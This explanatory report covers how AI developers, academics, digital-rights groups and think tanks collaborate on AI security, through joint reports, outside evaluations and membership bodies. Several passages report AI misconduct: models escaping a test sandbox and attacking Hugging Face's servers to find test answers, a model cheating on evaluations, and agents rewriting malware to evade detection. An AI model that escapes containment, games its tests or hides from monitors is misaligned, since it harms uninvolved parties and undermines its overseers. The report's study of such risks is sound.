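# How AI companies, academics and civil-society groups work together on security risks

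## Who takes part, what each side brings, and how to tell the forms apart

Since about 2017, companies that build artificial intelligence have worked with university researchers, digital-rights organisations and security think tanks on its security risks. An early result was the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, written by people from all four kinds of organisation. The work has since expanded to include standing membership bodies, outside testing of models, company-run associations and government-convened consortia. The partners are unequal because a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time, own the systems, and nearly everyone else needs their permission to inspect their internal workings.

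### What counts as a security risk

A security risk is the risk that the use of an AI system, an attack on it, or its own behaviour compromises the safety of people, organisations or states. Ten years ago the field was much narrower. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Security Priorities* that early work dealt mostly with inputs that fool image classifiers and with poisoned training data. They now include in the field the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the use of models to help hackers, and the containment of AI agents that may attack the systems they run in. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market, mostly fall outside security.

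Developers can watch for misuse by people in their own logs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, probably tied to Russian state espionage, that used the company's model Claude at every stage of its operations. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected. Anthropic's investigators identified more than 20 targeted organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and makers of drone components.

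Attackers can break in to steal an AI model's weights, but they can also copy much of its ability through its public interface. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that rival laboratories had run over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on the answers. Companies routinely use this technique, called distillation, on their own models, so Anthropic's complaint is about the false accounts and the breach of its terms. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, Anthropic named the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. US security agencies later issued their own warning, and China rejected the American allegations.

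Until July 2026, harmful actions by AI systems themselves were largely confined to laboratory experiments. That month, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking ability in a sealed environment with some safeguards turned down. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, reports that the models found an unknown software flaw and broke out around 9 July. They moved through OpenAI's network to the open internet and inferred that the answers to their test might be on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They attacked those servers from 11 to 13 July, until Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on 18 or 19 July. Covino and colleagues call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case in which AI models compromised an uninvolved party's systems from start to finish on their own.

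### What each participant has, lacks and risks

Developers have the models, the usage data and the records of what went wrong. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used such data to study 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 observed actions to a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The share of accounts they scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Outsiders could not have done this study and cannot easily check it, because the company picked the accounts, wrote the scoring method and holds the logs.

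Developers lack intelligence about their most dangerous opponents and a way to make their assurances believable. Gekker and colleagues point out that private laboratories face state spies but have limited access to classified threat intelligence and no established channels for a coordinated response. On credibility, an article in Fortune (2026) argues that insurers struggle to cover catastrophic AI risk because no trusted third party has assessed it. Yet any outsider a company lets in could leak information. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal to place outside assessors deep inside developers, lists security, intellectual property and legal exposure as the risks that the terms of access must limit. The legal worry is understandable, since two experts quoted by Common Dreams noted that several attorneys general had shown interest in looking into the Hugging Face attack.

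Academics bring methods and scholarly standing. When governments wanted an assessment of AI risk that many countries would accept, they chose a university professor, Yoshua Bengio, to lead the writing team and gave it full discretion over the content. What academics lack most is access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) reported that outside evaluators could often do no more than send a model prompts and read its answers, and that they rarely if ever saw training data or a model's internals. An academic who accepts better access on a company's terms may lose the freedom to publish, or may have to stop the work if the company withdraws its support. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts a team as independent if it can choose what to evaluate, design the methods, repeat the work, publish and continue, all without anyone's approval.

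Digital-rights organisations, such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Access Now, defend privacy, free expression and other rights in technology, and they hear from people targeted by misuse. Anthropic's misuse report covers surveillance systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents. The company could see the operators' side of those cases, but the dissidents are more likely to turn to a group like Access Now, which runs a helpline for activists and journalists under digital attack. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) therefore gives civil society the task of reporting risk signals and actual impacts from real-world use.

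These groups also bring public trust, which they risk losing. A rights group that puts its name to a weak joint project loses some credibility and may be accused of capture, meaning that its judgement has shifted in favour of the companies it watches. Its concerns can also be excluded from the agenda. Before the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, the Center for Democracy and Technology and other civil-society representatives urged a focus on risks to people's rights, in a statement that *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) cites. The first *International AI Safety Report*, which that summit set in motion, covered bias and privacy. The second dropped both to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. This was sensible because a United Nations panel was to take up the broader questions, but it left digital-rights groups with less to say about the report.

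Security think tanks know how attackers work, and officials listen to them. RAND, an American research institute with long ties to the US defence establishment, produced a scale of five security levels for AI laboratories. According to estimates given by Gekker and colleagues, a laboratory using only private money could reach level 3, defence against moderately sophisticated attackers, in about a year, and level 4 in two to three years. Level 5, defence against a state with a billion-dollar budget, would take at least five years and the active help of national security agencies. RAND is writing the detailed requirements for level 5 with a task force of laboratories, government security experts and academics, a group few other institutions could assemble.

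A think tank risks promoting its partners' commercial interests. Three of the people who wrote *AI Security Priorities* work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to AI laboratories, and the paper recommends more security testing. According to its disclosure statement, the recommendations could expand Irregular's market. RAND gave that statement to the peer reviewers before they began, and readers can at least take the conflict of interest into account.

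Not every organisation fits one of the four categories. The second *International AI Safety Report* lists RAND, the Royal Society and NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry, among its civil-society reviewers. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them, belongs to civil society by definition but works more like a laboratory. Its evaluations also show how much outside work depends on company consent. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of which came out of partnerships with developers. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download.

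### Collaboration and its neighbours

In a collaboration, a company and at least one outside party each do part of the work and have some say over the result. Three other relationships can be mistaken for collaboration.

One form is consultation, in which outsiders comment and the party that asked them decides. For the *International AI Safety Report*, the outsiders included AI companies. 18 firms, including OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, reviewed a draft alongside some 30 civil-society bodies, and the writers adopted the suggestions they thought appropriate. More often, a company writes the document and is free to ignore the outsiders' comments.

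In sponsorship, the company pays and others do the work. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing from others. It discloses which companies pay and accepts no funding that depends on results. Companies can also give support other than money. AVERI, an auditing institute, audited Google DeepMind without compensation and refuses money from frontier companies and their executives. But MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that AVERI accepts free use of models from six firms. A sponsored project can also be a collaboration, provided the people doing the work keep some real control over it.

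Campaigners put pressure on companies from outside and have no obligations to them. On 29 July 2026, eight days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) wrote an open letter to Congress. Campaigning can lead to demands for better collaboration. For example, the experts in Common Dreams wanted a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and then bring in specialists such as METR.

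Arrangements in which a company pays an outside group to test a model and may veto what the group publishes are hard to classify. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that many early "external" audits were roughly like this. The developer chose and financed the assessor, set the scope, and in some cases could suppress a bad result. According to *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023), scrutiny is independent only if the developer gives up some control over four things: who the scrutinisers are and how they are paid, what they examine and by what methods, how much access they get, and what happens to their findings. A company that chooses and pays the testers and can veto publication keeps control of the first and last. That is enough to keep an unwelcome finding from the public, so the arrangement is sponsorship, even if the company calls it a partnership.

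METR's test of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was somewhat different. METR took no fee and used its own tests. OpenAI supplied the model, including a version without the usual safeguards, and the raw text of its reasoning, which *Frontier AI Auditing* had described five months earlier as almost never available. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR (2026) says the informal understanding was that these staff would check only for confidential material, and that METR changed none of its conclusions. OpenAI still had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warned that the exercise "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight".

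This counts as collaboration because METR controlled the methods and could publish anything based only on public information. It also published the unflattering finding that the model cheated on its tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. Still, on the scale in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, even "partial" independence requires control over both design and publication, and METR had full control only over design.

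### Six questions for comparing the forms

A body's name is a poor guide to how it works, since "partnership", "forum" and "consortium" can each describe almost any arrangement. Six questions are more useful for telling the forms apart.

1. Who convenes? The convener calls the participants together, chooses them and sets the agenda. RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, drew on 39 experts from companies, government and civil society for its work on safe outside access to models. After the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, OpenAI itself engaged the outside reviewers.

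2. Who pays, and does the payer also choose? Miles Brundage of AVERI has floated a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select", along with a common fund from the whole industry.

3. Who decides? The answer often differs for the scope, the methods, the findings and their publication, as it did for METR. Gekker and colleagues want partnerships between governments and laboratories to write such rights down, and suggest a joint board for independent audits so that neither side dominates.

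4. What do the members share? It may be opinions at a workshop, access to a model, internal documents or confidential reports of attacks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that the parties settle access before a review begins and agree on how assessors can ask for more, because the important finding may be one that nobody planned for.

5. What binds the members? A public promise binds least, a contract more, and a statute most. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025, and observe that most such efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some practices into law.

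6. How long is it meant to last? The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack gave two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, six days, according to Platformer. American partnerships between government and industry, which Gekker and colleagues take as a model for securing laboratories, often rest on contracts of more than twenty years.

The last question is about intentions, which are separate from whether a collaboration proves durable. A collaboration can be durable in three senses. The body may survive, with staff, money and meetings. The different kinds of partner may stay in it, which is a stricter test because a body can outlive the departure of every rights group that helped to found it. Or its work may keep affecting what companies do. A collaboration can be durable in one sense and fail in another. METR has tested models with developers'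 cooperation since March 2023 without any joint institution, and a six-day inquiry may alter a company's security practice for years. The third kind of durability is the hardest to observe from outside, since the evidence is usually in the company's own records.

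## Joint reports and shared research agendas

The lightest form of collaboration is a temporary group that meets, writes a document and disbands. It needs no constitution or permanent staff, and its members remain free to act alone afterwards. The document may be a joint report, which describes a problem and recommends action, or a research agenda, which lists questions the group thinks other people should work on. Many documents combine the two.

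The best-known example in AI security is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Brundage, Avin and colleagues. The 100-page report surveys how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to threaten other people's security. An appendix describes how the report was produced, so outsiders can follow most of the process.

### The Oxford workshop

The work began with a workshop in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017, called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". Miles Brundage of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired it. Their centres organised it with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, so all the organisers were academic. According to a notice by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, they invited experts in cybersecurity, AI governance,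 AI safety, counter-terrorism and law enforcement, but the published list of participants includes no police force or government department.

The workshop ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it or where that person works. This makes it easier for a company employee to describe a weakness in the company's systems, or for a campaigner to concede a point. It also means that readers cannot trace an argument to its source. Brundage and Avin's group listed the attendees but attributed no opinions to them, so outsiders cannot tell whether company staff and digital-rights advocates disagreed, or about what.

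On the first morning, specialists gave background talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, with an emphasis on neglected risks. In the afternoon, participants split into small groups to discuss security domains and attack scenarios, and then possible defences. A smaller group returned on the second day and agreed that the field needed a research agenda. To focus the writing, they voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and tractable. The appendix does not list the options, the result or who was present for the vote, so outsiders cannot check how closely the report followed it.

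The authors wrote a draft from the workshop notes and their own research, then sent it to all the attendees and to other specialists. The organisers had expected to produce an agenda within months, but it took a year. OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018) describes "almost a year of sustained work" with the other partners. Deepfakes, videos in which software swaps one person's face for another's, spread online in late 2017, and the delay allowed the authors to include them as a current example.

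The appendix and the title page show who took part at each stage. The table counts each person under the first institution listed beside their name.

| Type of institution | Workshop participants | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and their research centres | 22 | 17 |
| AI companies | 7 | 3 |
| Cybersecurity companies | 0 | 2 |
| Security think tanks | 1 | 2 |
| Digital-rights organisations | 1 | 1 |
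| Other non-profits and funders | 4 | 1 |
| Investors | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 36 | 26 |

Academics made up the majority of both participants and authors. Many worked for the conveners, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which supplied 10 participants and 11 authors.

Companies contributed less to the report than it might seem. Google, its subsidiary DeepMind and Microsoft sent five people to the Oxford workshop, but none became an author. The three company authors all worked for OpenAI, then a non-profit, and one of them had attended the workshop as an employee of a charity. Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, counted 14 institutions behind the report, of which OpenAI was the only AI developer. The report's publication was therefore not evidence that the industry agreed with it.

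Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) was the only person who represented digital rights at either stage. He is fifth of the report's 26 authors, who are listed in order of contribution. The report also uses a chart of progress in image recognition from an EFF project that tracked what AI systems could do.

Only 16 of the 26 authors attended the Oxford meeting, although VICE reported that 26 researchers had met there. The other ten, including both authors from the cybersecurity company Endgame, joined later. Twenty of the meeting's 36 participants did not become authors.

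### What the authors recommended

Brundage and colleagues considered only technologies that already existed or were plausible within five years. They divided the threats into digital security (such as automated hacking), physical security (such as attacks with drones) and political security (such as surveillance and propaganda). Their central argument was that AI reduces the effort an attack takes. Without AI, a fraudster who wants to send convincing personal emails has to research each victim, and so must choose between a few good attacks and many crude ones. AI weakens that trade-off. They expected AI to increase the number of attackers and victims, and to make some entirely new attacks possible.

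They made four recommendations:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate, prevent and limit malicious uses. They should also avoid measures that obstruct research unless the benefits are commensurate.
2. AI researchers should take seriously the dual-use nature of their work, meaning that the same technology can serve beneficial and harmful ends. They should let this influence what they study, and warn the people concerned when they can foresee harm.
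3. The field should import good practices from areas with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security.
4. The discussion should include more kinds of people, among them civil society, national security experts, businesses that use AI and the general public.

The first pair responded to a vicious circle that workshop participants had described. Policymakers understood too little about the technology and might regulate it badly. Researchers avoided discussing misuse because they feared damage to the field's reputation, less funding and premature regulation, and their silence left policymakers no better informed.

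The recommendations are very general, but the four areas for further research are more concrete. One is learning from cybersecurity, which includes red teaming (deliberately attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses), confidential reporting of flaws, security features in AI chips, and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a certain property. Participants were quite sceptical that anyone could verify complex AI systems this way. They also discussed a chip that would not release a copy of a trained model until the original had been deleted, so that the number of dangerous systems could not grow unnoticed.

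Another area was openness. Researchers might assess the risks of a result before publishing it, or share it only with trusted organisations. Companies might also keep a model on their own servers and let customers use it under conditions, known in the report as central access licensing. A third area, the culture of responsibility, included ethics teaching and protection for whistleblowers. The last, technological and policy solutions, ranged from privacy protection to the monitoring of hardware, data and talent. Most of these ideas also appeared in an appendix as questions for other researchers.

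### How they dealt with disagreement

"There remain many disagreements between the co-authors of this report", Brundage and colleagues admitted near the end. They found several ways to publish anyway.

One decision was to cover only direct malicious use of AI. The report left out the concentration of power in the organisations that control AI, although some participants thought this was the biggest threat from the technology. The organisers had also put a related subject on the programme, the political problems of owning and regulating advanced AI. The report also left out mass unemployment, accidents, and races in which developers neglect safety to get ahead of each other.

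Narrowing the scope was a reasonable way to get the report finished, but it did not affect the partners equally. A developer loses little when a report on AI security leaves out the power of developers, which may be the most important part of the subject for a digital-rights organisation. The report's strategic analysis still touched on that power. It predicted that small firms, poorer states and individuals would depend on cheap defences from technology giants or non-profits, and noted that relying on the giants would further concentrate data and power. The narrow scope is also dated, because it would exclude the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out without anyone instructing them to.

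The partners' interests differed most obviously on openness, and on this subject the paper raised questions instead of making proposals. Machine-learning researchers at that time published most of their methods and often their code, and the paper asked whether it might sometimes be right to delay or withhold a finding. It aimed to start a discussion, and it stressed the benefits of open research. A note in the margin warned against using fears of misuse to justify more secrecy than necessary, for instance when the real motive is commercial competition. The paper said that anyone who introduced new restrictions should explain them publicly so that others could judge the reasons.

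The authors also stated that the workshop's participants did not necessarily endorse all the findings. Such a disclaimer makes it easier for people to attend, particularly if their employers have not approved the text. But it also means that the 36 names are evidence only of consultation.

When the report came out, each partner could emphasise the parts it liked. EFF wrote that it was particularly concerned about combining AI with insecure computers, which it considered a poor platform for high-stakes machine learning. Its short statement did not mention restrictions on publishing. OpenAI's list of potential solutions included pre-publication risk assessment and selective sharing among "a small set of trusted organizations".

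### The reception in 2018

The publicity was more alarming than the report. The University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm* presented it as a "clarion call" about a "clear and present danger" and described threats in the coming decade, although the report covered only technology plausible within five years. The press highlighted the drones, the fake videos and a scenario in which attackers use a cleaning robot to deliver a bomb.

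The British analyst Jon Collins raised a more serious objection in *What's missing from the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence report?* (2018). He pointed out that security professionals calculate risk as probability multiplied by impact, but the report repeatedly called threats "plausible" without estimating how likely they were. Collins argued that without such estimates, nobody can decide which threats to deal with first. This is a fair criticism of a document meant to guide priorities, even if any numbers for 2018 would have been rough guesses. The second-day vote did not fill the gap because it ranked countermeasures, not threats.

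Collins also complained that three of the four recommendations called for AI research to get more priority, and perhaps more money. This complaint is harder to support from the wording, because none of the four asks for money, though the report does call elsewhere for more public and private funding. Collins was more perceptive about EFF, which made a real concession for an organisation known for openness when it put its name to a report that described dangers in sharing everything by default.

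Futurism's *Making AI More Secret Could Prevent Us From Making It Better* objected to the ideas on openness. It argued that companies already kept many of their algorithms secret, that outsiders often could not reproduce published results, and that researchers needed access to find biases. More secrecy could make these problems worse without stopping determined attackers. The article exaggerated when it said the authors wanted to keep AI "in the hands of a select few", since they had recommended studying restrictions and had warned against abusing them. Still, a warning cannot stop a company from citing security when it wants to keep its work secret for commercial reasons.

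Others thought the danger was overstated. In Gizmodo's *New Report on Emerging AI Risks Paints a Grim Future*, Ilia Kolochenko, head of the security firm High-Tech Bridge, called machine learning an "auxiliary accelerator" for criminals who mostly succeeded because of basic security failures. Kolochenko expected no substantial digital risks from AI for at least five years, partly because developing it cost more than criminals could afford. As a forecast about hacking up to 2023, this was more accurate than Gizmodo suggested. But Kolochenko assumed that attackers would have to develop their own AI, when they could rent it instead, as the espionage group that ran its operations with Claude did.

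### Which ideas others took up

Some of the proposals on openness quickly became practice. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, citing the risk of misuse. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now normally sell their strongest models through central access. Brundage and colleagues had warned that even with central access, someone could extract a model's abilities through its public interface, which is essentially what Anthropic accused its Chinese rivals of doing.

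The report's influence on these changes is uncertain. Companies were already selling image recognition and similar services from their own servers in 2018, as the authors noted, and had commercial reasons to continue. Red teaming came from the military and computer security. The report may have hastened the changes among people who read it, but developers would probably have made many of them without it.

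Other proposals have yet to be carried out. When Gekker and colleagues asked experts in 2026 which areas of AI security were most important, dedicated systems for sharing reports of threats and incidents came second. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues had suggested copying the information-sharing centres through which companies in other industries already warned each other of attacks. Tamper-proof hardware to protect model weights came eighth in the 2026 ranking. Formal verification came ninth, with the limited aim of proving that a system cannot take specific dangerous actions, such as sending its own weights elsewhere. Red teaming was routine by then, but its most demanding form still lacked agreed specifications. The experts considered writing them the second most cost-effective thing to do.

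These ideas had circulated for eight years with respected backers, but no organisation was responsible for putting them into effect. The 2018 group had never set out to take on that role.

### Company authors from 2020 to 2025

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (April 2020) kept the basic format, but its lead author, Brundage, had since moved to OpenAI, a developer. Avin was again among the main writers. Nearly 60 people from about 30 organisations put their names to the report, which proposed ten ways for developers to make their safety claims checkable, including outside audits, rewards for people who report flaws, shared records of incidents, and public money for academics' computing. As in 2018, most contributors did not vouch for every part of the text.

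The change of subject mattered more than the number of authors. The 2018 work dealt with other people's misuse of AI, while the new report dealt with why anyone should believe the developers, and OpenAI employees helped write it. A company can gain credibility from such a report without accepting any of the checks in it, but outsiders can later ask why the company has not adopted measures that its own staff recommended.

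*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (January 2023) was a smaller project that began with a workshop in October 2021. Researchers from OpenAI, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Stanford Internet Observatory brought together 30 specialists in disinformation, machine learning and policy. Six authors then spent more than a year writing the paper. They looked for possible countermeasures at each stage of a propaganda campaign: building a model, gaining access to it, spreading its output and getting readers to believe the message.

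This division of labour is probably the best argument for joint authorship. OpenAI's staff knew how the models worked and what restricting access could achieve, while the academics knew how propagandists operated. Half a dozen authors can also each be held responsible for the whole argument, unlike 60. The drawback is that joint reports are slow to produce. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two months before this one came out, so millions of people already had access to the technology.

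*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025) had about 40 authors, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. A human or another AI system can read this text and may catch a plan to cheat or cause harm. The paper warned that this opportunity could be lost, because new training methods could make the reasoning misleading or let models reason without words. It asked developers to measure how well they could monitor a model's reasoning, and to consider the results when deciding how to train and release the model.

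Rivals could sign this paper fairly easily because it revealed no trade secrets and a developer that preserved readable reasoning would benefit too. The 2018 report had addressed policymakers, while this paper's intended readers included the signatories' own employers. That made action easier, although an employee's signature did not commit the company.

### Governments as conveners

The companies, by contrast, wrote none of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Governments commissioned the series, and the British government's AI Security Institute shares the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Besides the chair, Bengio and colleagues name 33 writers, who work for universities, research institutes and non-profits, or independently, and none lists an AI developer as an employer.

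More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated representatives to an expert advisory panel, which could give only technical feedback. The report names China among the nominating countries, but not the United States, home to most of the leading developers. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the panel, to a group of senior academic advisers, and to the company and civil-society reviewers. The chair is ultimately responsible for the result.

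This arrangement gives companies less control over the text than shared authorship does. An OpenAI employee who is a co-author can refuse to sign until a sentence changes, whereas an OpenAI reviewer can only object to it. Civil-society groups also have less control as reviewers. The civil-society reviewers include the Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns for an open internet, but not EFF, which helped write the 2018 report, or Access Now.

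The writers narrowed their subject to frontier risks after what Bengio calls "extensive consultation", but did not vote on priorities or rank the risks. They make no policy recommendations, so governments that disagree about regulation can support the same document. For this edition, they also drew on scenarios and forecasts from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Forecasting Research Institute. This gives policymakers a range of possible futures to weigh, which partly addresses the complaint Collins had made about the 2018 report.

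Singapore's government used a different procedure for the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an agenda for technical safety research. Before the meeting, the writers drafted the agenda by updating the 2025 edition with material from the *International AI Safety Report* and other research agendas. They sent the draft to a 14-member steering committee and all the participants. More than 100 people from 13 countries then discussed it in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026. After several rounds of comments, the writers kept what they judged to be points of broad agreement. They sorted these into four areas (risk assessment, development, control and societal resilience) but did not rank or score them.

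The companies had more influence here than in Bengio's report. The steering committee included Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, alongside academics, non-profits and a Singaporean official. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta contributed, as did those of Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. Few other documents list people from both American and Chinese developers. None of the contributors worked for the three Chinese companies that Anthropic had accused of copying Claude.

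The participants could agree partly because they looked for what the Consensus calls areas of mutual interest, where competitors lose little by cooperating. It gives the example of Boeing and Airbus, which share safety information while competing for sales. It does not cover policy research. Because the Consensus includes only points of broad agreement, it is a good guide to what rivals might do together, but it is likely to omit work that any one of them considers against its interests.

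### Priorities by score

*AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) is the closest of the recent documents to the 2018 report, and is much more explicit about how its priorities were chosen. Researchers from RAND and the security firm Irregular designed the process and began by interviewing senior experts to collect possible priorities. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then refined the list at a workshop and scored each item for importance. Seven other experts judged how difficult each would be to carry out.

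An item's importance is its average score. To estimate cost-effectiveness, Gekker and colleagues compared importance with the effort required and with how much others were already doing. Effort means organisational difficulty and coordination as well as money. The top ten lists for importance and cost-effectiveness shared only two items, information sharing and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents, so there were 18 priorities in all. A national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first for importance but missed the top ten for cost-effectiveness. An online collection of trusted security tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness. It is far less ambitious, but someone could start it at once.

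This is an improvement on an unpublished vote, but with only 14 people scoring, one or two changes of mind could alter the order of neighbouring items. The scores decided only the ranking. Individual specialists wrote the detailed proposals afterwards, partly from their own knowledge, so not everything in the text carries the group's authority.

Irregular's conflict of interest matters here because the firm contributed to the method, which ranked specifications for red teaming second for cost-effectiveness. Another author, Everett Smith, co-founded a company that makes tools for overseeing AI agents, a subject that has its own chapter. RAND asked its peer reviewers to check specifically whether the method could have favoured such interests, but this does not prove that the interests had no effect. The 2018 report, by contrast, gave readers no scoring method to examine.

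The authors came from seven institutions, including RAND, Irregular, the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks and the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford. None was a digital-rights organisation, and neither EFF nor Access Now is listed among the contributors to the Singapore Consensus. The fourth recommendation of 2018, to bring in more kinds of people, has had mixed results. Far more countries and companies now take part, but digital-rights groups like the one Eckersley represented have a smaller role in these documents than they had then.

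Some of the same people also work on several of these reports. Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report* and sat on Singapore's steering committee, and Stephen Casper was a lead writer in Singapore and a writer on Bengio's report. Five people who wrote the 2018 report, including Brundage, informally reviewed Bengio's in 2026. This overlap helps ideas survive after a group disbands, but it also makes agreement between two such reports weaker confirmation than it may appear.

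### Influence without obligation

These documents are not binding, but they can still be useful to people who have power of their own. An official proposing a rule can cite a report that developers helped to write, and an employee can use it to argue for a safety measure inside a company. Funders and students can find neglected problems in it. The meetings also introduce people who may later need to call each other in an emergency.

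Brundage and colleagues hoped for more than this, and pointed to the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA, genetic material combined from different organisms. The scientists supported a moratorium on certain experiments and began work on ways to contain the organisms. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, could make the scientists' advice a condition of its grants. The 2018 report had no comparable body behind it. It addressed "policymakers" and "researchers" in general, set no deadlines, and gave no one the job of checking what happened next.

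Publishing a series of reports allows some of that checking. The 2026 Singapore report could compare that year with the one before, and it made societal resilience a separate area because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. If a group disbands after one report, someone else has to start again to make such a correction.

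## Standing membership organisations

A permanent organisation can do the work that nobody does after a temporary group disbands. Its staff can revise a document, ask companies whether they followed it, and arrange the next meeting. But its members must agree on how to govern it and must find money for it every year.

The main example in AI is the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded in September 2016, five months before the Oxford workshop. Security is only part of its remit. Its timeline of its first decade, *Progress Through Partnership*, lists "safety-critical AI" as one of four topics for its first working groups in 2018, alongside fairness, labour and AI's effects on society.

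### How the Partnership on AI works

Companies and non-profits have equal numbers of seats on the Partnership on AI's board. According to the organisation's *Transparency and Governance*, six non-profit directors originally served alongside directors from Apple, Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and Google, which shares its seat with DeepMind. Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board for Partnership* (2017) lists Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts and Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation, a large American funder, among the non-profit directors. An employee of Microsoft and then one of Apple chaired the board until 2026, when Jatin Aythora of the BBC's research department took over.

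The directors approve the overall strategy and decide who may join, but they do not decide what individual projects conclude. A company on the board therefore has no formal way to remove a recommendation that would cost it money, though it can still influence which subjects the staff take up. That influence matters in a small organisation, and the Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026) suggests that the Partnership had only about 28 employees in 2024.

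Companies pay an annual contribution, which the Partnership treats as general support so that no company can pay for a particular project. Companies supplied 53% of its revenue in 2025, and philanthropies supplied 47%. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, a compilation of its tax returns, shows that it took in $17.7 million in its first two financial years and spent $3.8 million. It then spent more than it received every year from 2019 to 2023, and its net assets fell from $13.9 million to $6.6 million. In 2024 it had a small surplus, on revenue of $9 million. The best-paid employee listed in its 2019 return was Peter Eckersley, who had represented EFF in the 2018 report on malicious uses.

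Partners contribute to documents through steering committees, which advise on a subject over several years, and through working groups on particular projects. The Partnership makes the final decision, and says that partners "collectively contribute, but never individually dictate". Rivals and critics can belong on these terms because none of them has to endorse the result. However, outsiders may not know whose views they are reading. VentureBeat (2020) observed that the Partnership published its members' names but rarely revealed which of them had contributed to a position paper.

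### Who belongs

In October 2018 the Partnership had more than 70 members, as Dai reported for the South China Morning Post. Two years later it had more than 100, over half of them non-profit, civic or human-rights groups. The Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) lists about 140 members. On a rough count, 25 are businesses and a similar number are universities or their research centres. Most of the rest are non-profits, with a few public bodies such as South Korea's AI safety institute. Businesses make up less than a fifth of the members but have half the board seats and provide more than half the money.

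Many of the businesses use AI but do not develop frontier models. They include the banks Capital One and JPMorganChase, the group that runs IKEA's shops, and the law firm A&O Shearman. Peter Van Dyck, a partner at the law firm, said membership gave it "a seat at the table where global AI norms are shaped", which helped it advise clients.

The Partnership has fewer rights groups as members than it did in 2020. The ACLU, Article 19 and the Center for Democracy and Technology are on the 2025 membership list, but EFF, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, all members in 2020, are not. The list does not include reasons for their departure. Anthropic is not on the list either, although one of its employees helped with the Partnership's guidance on releasing AI models.

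The Partnership also lost its only Chinese developer. Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, joined in October 2018. Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, called this "an important step toward building a truly global partnership" (CNN, 2018). Baidu left in 2020, at a time of growing tension between China and the United States. IndiaAI reported that Baidu cited financial constraints and said it was discussing renewal. Financial constraints are an odd reason for a company of Baidu's size to give, though it may have thought membership poor value.

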